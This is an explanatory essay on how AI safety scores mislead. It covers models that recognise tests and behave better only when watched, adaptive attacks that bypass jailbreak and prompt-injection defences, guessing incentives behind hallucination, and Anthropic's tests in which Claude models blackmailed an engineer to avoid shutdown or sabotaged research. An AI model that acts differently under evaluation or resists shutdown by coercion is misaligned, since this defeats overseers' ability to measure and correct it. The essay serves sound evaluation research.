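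These figures are approximate. All the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of transcripts affects the result. Public transcripts may also differ from what a company's customers type. A model that can spot a test when asked might not consider the possibility unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on this last point. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7.

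Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* edited the written reasoning of eight open models to insert or delete remarks about being tested, and the models' answers changed only slightly. But according to Bharadwaj's summary, work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute compared two closely related open models and found that the newer one mentioned being tested more often, and that this inflated its measured safety. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may behave better when they detect a test, but may also comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

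A model's writing may also not reliably show what it has recognised. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, rather than relying on the model's remarks. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Anthropic changed the features directly, although suppressing them might have disturbed the model in other ways.

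A model may not need to recognise a particular test to score better on it. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) trained models from three families on documents describing typical features of evaluations, and the models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks. Descriptions of benchmarks are common on the web, so ordinary training data could have a similar effect without any developer intending it.

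Even if recognising a test only occasionally changes a model's behaviour, it could reverse a ranking. Suppose model X misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 2%. Model Y misbehaves in only 5% of real cases and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 5%, and a leaderboard would rank X as safer. Hardt's defence of rankings can't accommodate this kind of distortion, because the distortion favours some models over others. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, so a safety score could rise with capability for this reason alone. The method in *Safetywashing* could not distinguish such a rise from a real improvement.

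Li and colleagues recommend publishing safety results alongside a measure of how easily models recognise each benchmark. Readers could then give less weight to a good score on an easily recognised test, though they still wouldn't know how the model behaves elsewhere. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. An evaluator reporting on one model can do that, but the organisers of a leaderboard would have to leave the model out or rank it on behaviour that it might show only in tests.

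## Which alignment results the scores reward

Researchers use safety scores to compare finished models and to decide which methods to develop and publish. If a score rewards the wrong thing, a field can spend years on methods that don't make models safer. *Safetywashing* looked for such scores by comparing them with models' general capability. Another way to find them is to run harder tests on methods or models that scored well. Researchers have done this for defences against manipulated inputs, chatbots' factual answers, tools that interpret a model's internal activity, and training meant to stop models from committing blackmail and sabotage.

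### Defences that failed stronger attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with changes too faint to see that make a model label it a lorry. Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. If $C(x)$ is the set of all permitted alterations of a picture $x$, the true robust accuracy of a model $f$ on $n$ pictures is

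$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in C(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and the bracket counts as 1 if the model gives it and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a single successful alteration makes the whole picture a failure.

Nobody can try every alteration, so researchers try some and take the minimum over those. This means the measured score on a given set of pictures can be too high but never too low. Suppose a defence withstands a standard attack on 800 of 1,000 pictures, for a score of 80%. If an attack designed for this defence then succeeds on 700 of those 800, the score drops to 10%, although the model hasn't changed. The people proposing a defence usually choose the attacks too, and they have less reason to work hard on the attacks than on the defence, the same imbalance that leads to weak baselines.

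*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. Standard attacks search for a harmful alteration by following the model's gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input would affect the output. Some defences scored well because they made the gradient useless for this search, although the harmful alterations still existed.

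Researchers came to accept that they should evaluate a defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence, but defences evaluated this way still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences that reviewers at ICLR and two other leading conferences had accepted. The developers had tried to follow the advice on adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 defences. The defences illustrate a range of strategies and are not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails.

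No single attack would have worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is awkward for a leaderboard, which needs to give every entry the same test. A fixed set of attacks would show only which defences resist those attacks, and developers could climb the ranking by preparing specifically for them.

The same weakness later appeared in defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page.

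### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why hallucinations survive training meant to remove them. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

False answers originate in the first stage of training rather than in scoring. In this stage, a language model learns to imitate text, and some facts follow no pattern it could learn. By Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that most tests discourage this.

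Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right averages $p$ points by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points. The expected score for answering is

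$$p - (1-p)k,$$

which is positive only when $p > k/(1+k)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, a test designer sets $k/(1+k) = t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

If the threshold is 75%, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 30% confident would then expect $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ points from answering, so it should say "I don't know" and take the 0. (The paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

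| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model wins. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets eight right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the second model wins by 68 to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the second model's 32 wrong answers reduce its score to 36, and the first model wins.

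Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench and all six tests from the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but under the grading instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

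So they don't think another hallucination benchmark would help much. A developer who made a model more cautious would gain points on that benchmark but lose them on most of the others. They want the main benchmarks to adopt penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. A single model could then adjust its answers and do well under both large and small penalties, whereas a secret threshold favors cautious models when penalties are large and bold ones when they are small.

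The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only how a model should behave to get the highest score. The claim that this incentive explains why real models still hallucinate is an inference from how benchmarks work. Confirming it would require an experiment, such as training the same model under different grading rules and comparing how often it guesses.

### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

At least one prominent test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, now penalises wrong answers. The testing firm that launched it, Artificial Analysis (2025), blamed penalty-free grading for encouraging models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. The firm accepted that an uncertain answer can be useful in other work, such as writing code. On the test's difficult questions, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

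Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This amounts to a threshold of 50%. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In the example above, the bold model's rate is 100% and the cautious model's is 0%.

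The leading companies' models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

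These rates don't measure how many questions a model answers correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67, so it must answer about 12% incorrectly. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The share is about the same for OpenAI's models, but they miss more questions.

The same figures show how much the ranking depends on the penalty. In the table, only the scores with a penalty of 1 are published. The rest, including Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy, were calculated from rounded figures and could be off by a few points.

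| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by seven points with no penalty but loses by six with a penalty of 1. Gemini 4 Argon has the least knowledge of the four models, but it would be the best choice for someone who needs to be 90% sure of an answer. The models might have answered differently if the instructions had stated a larger penalty.

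Most of these models do much better than those of late 2025, even though the new version of the test dropped its easiest questions. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from caution rather than knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) still gives knowledge more weight in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra but still took second place in that ranking because it improved elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues would expect this when a single test penalises guessing and most others don't.

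At least one benchmark of ordinary work now uses their preferred remedy. In a set of legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a document gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

Developers' own figures can give a very different impression. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model. These figures don't contradict the 50% from Artificial Analysis, because the measures differ, but both are called hallucination rates.

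### A convenient score for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. While a language model reads a word, that activity is a long list of numbers, and a single concept may be spread across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept, such as "text in French". In the basic design, training minimises

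$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |h_j|,$$

where $x$ is the original activity, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and $h_j$ is the strength of latent $j$. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so most researchers who proposed a new design judged it by how accurately it reconstructed the model's activity with a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that this score can reward a fault called feature absorption.

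Suppose one latent stands for "mammal" and another for "pig". A sentence about pigs should activate both. But the autoencoder can activate only the "pig" latent if that latent also encodes the information about mammals. The "mammal" latent then responds to every mammal except pigs. The score improves because the reconstruction is just as accurate with one active latent as with two. It doesn't reflect that a researcher who uses the "mammal" latent to find sentences about mammals will miss the ones about pigs.

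Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. One measure is whether a single latent can identify a known concept. Another is whether someone can use the latents to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse at reconstruction than the leading designs but came first on five of the eight measures. Larger autoencoders generally reconstructed the activity better, but most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew.

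Reconstruction, the old score, could identify a clearly outdated design but was a poor guide to choosing among the newer ones. The original design from 2023 reconstructed the activity worst, and other designs beat it on five of the eight measures. The results come mainly from one language model with about two billion parameters, and one of Matryoshka's advantages did not appear in a much smaller model.

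The new measures also had problems. David Chanin, who had helped create SAEBench, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He ran each measure repeatedly on the same autoencoder, tracked the scores during training, and built artificial data for which he knew the true concepts. Two measures of how well an autoencoder separates concepts failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell during training, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder was better than a trained one. At one setting, an autoencoder averaged 0.094 on one of these measures, but the scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

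Chanin concludes that nobody should use these two measures to evaluate autoencoders. Matryoshka had come first on five measures, including these two, so its advantage now rests on the other three. He also trained four slight variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best each time. Researchers usually compare designs with differences this small, but only seven of the 34 scores were reliable enough to distinguish the variants. The most dependable of the concept tests used 113 datasets, while the original version used five.

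These measurements don't test whether autoencoders help anyone make a model safer. Karvonen and colleagues say that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. A researcher could therefore set a record for reconstruction, or even for separating concepts, with a tool that is not the best one for the task it is meant to do.

### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models misbehave by putting them in fictional dilemmas. Claude acts as an agent with a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes took the unethical option. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several attempts to correct this.

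The researchers first tried the obvious approach of training on cases like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used responses in which the model also discussed its ethical reasons, which worked much better.

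Finally, they tried a different kind of training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. Claude itself is in no danger and has nothing to gain by misbehaving.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
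| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods would have tied for first place on a leaderboard based on these tests. But in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

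This is good causal evidence, since the researchers changed the training data and compared the results on both tests. Their comparison of released models points the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. This evidence is weaker because the two models also differ in many other ways.

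Other broad training also generalized. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

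How the advice was written also mattered. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. A test score wouldn't have explained this difference. The researchers found the cause by removing one step at a time, as in the ablation studies that critics of SOTA-chasing ask for.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the audit too covers a limited set of situations and may miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic designed the tests, the training and the audit, so an outside group might find failures that none of the three covers.

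### Work that earns no score

These cases show that scores have sometimes rewarded the wrong results, but not how common this is across safety research. Measuring that would require counting papers by type and tracking how often conferences accepted them and how they affected their authors' careers.

Karvonen and colleagues give direct testimony that scores influenced what people worked on. They write that the narrow range of earlier evaluations led many researchers to keep improving reconstruction despite its known limitations. This fits the complaint that reviewers look for a better number, although the researchers may have had nothing better to measure.

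Refuting a claim often takes more work than making it. A team can evaluate its own defence with a few standard attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues had to study 13 defences and devise suitable attacks for each. No ranking covers that work, though it can still bring recognition. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions that Nicholas Carlini and his group became known for their brief rebuttals of proposed defences.

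Negative results may be harder to publish. Anthropic reported that training on the test didn't carry over, but it did so alongside several methods that did. A team that had stopped when misbehaviour fell to 1% would have had an impressive result to publish, and running the audit could only have made it look worse. A researcher in that position can leave a misleading impression without hiding anything, just by not running the audit.

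Conceptual work can take a long time to affect the scores. Kalai and colleagues say they weren't the first to notice the flaw in right-or-wrong grading. Hallucination researchers had already studied penalties for wrong answers, and several large examinations for people had used them, including earlier versions of the American SAT, but most popular benchmarks still had none. Pointing out such a flaw doesn't raise any model's score, and fixing it may make familiar models look worse.

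Interpretability researchers don't agree on what the true concepts inside a language model would be. Answering that question might be worth more than another small gain in reconstruction, but no existing test could score the answer.

Some useful work is hard to grade. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their measures may miss the insights that researchers gain by examining latents one by one, and that labelled concepts cover only a small part of what a model represents. They also chose not to combine their eight measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and different users need different things. Keeping the measures separate makes the benchmark more informative but, by Hendrycks and Woodside's reasoning, will make it less popular.

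### What better measurement fixed

Better measurement exposed the problem in each of these cases. Without scores, researchers would have had to rely on developers' descriptions of their methods, which would probably have misled them for longer.

Measurement can also change what researchers do next. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* says that the guidelines Tramèr and colleagues wrote for adaptive attacks greatly reduced the number of poor defences that attract attention. The paper gives no figures for this, but it names adversarial training, in which a model learns from manipulated inputs, as one of the few approaches that kept some advantage under the stricter tests. Adversarial training still performs poorly, so the tests have also shown that the field is far from a general defence.

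However, the tests that exposed these failures were mostly unlike a public leaderboard. Experts had to adapt the attacks on defences to each target. Anthropic's audit was informative because the company had kept it separate from training. If Anthropic turned the audit into a public competition, developers could generate thousands of similar cases and train on them, as its own researchers had done with the blackmail test. That training would again raise the score, and someone would need another audit to find out whether the models had improved.

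SAEBench, a public benchmark, improved on the score that researchers had been using. But the audit that rejected two of its measures came more than a year after its release, and anyone who chose a design by those measures in the meantime may have chosen badly. Researchers also don't always apply the lessons from one area to the next. By the time *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared, they had known for at least seven years that a defence can look strong because the attacks on it are weak, yet stronger attacks still got past defences for language models.
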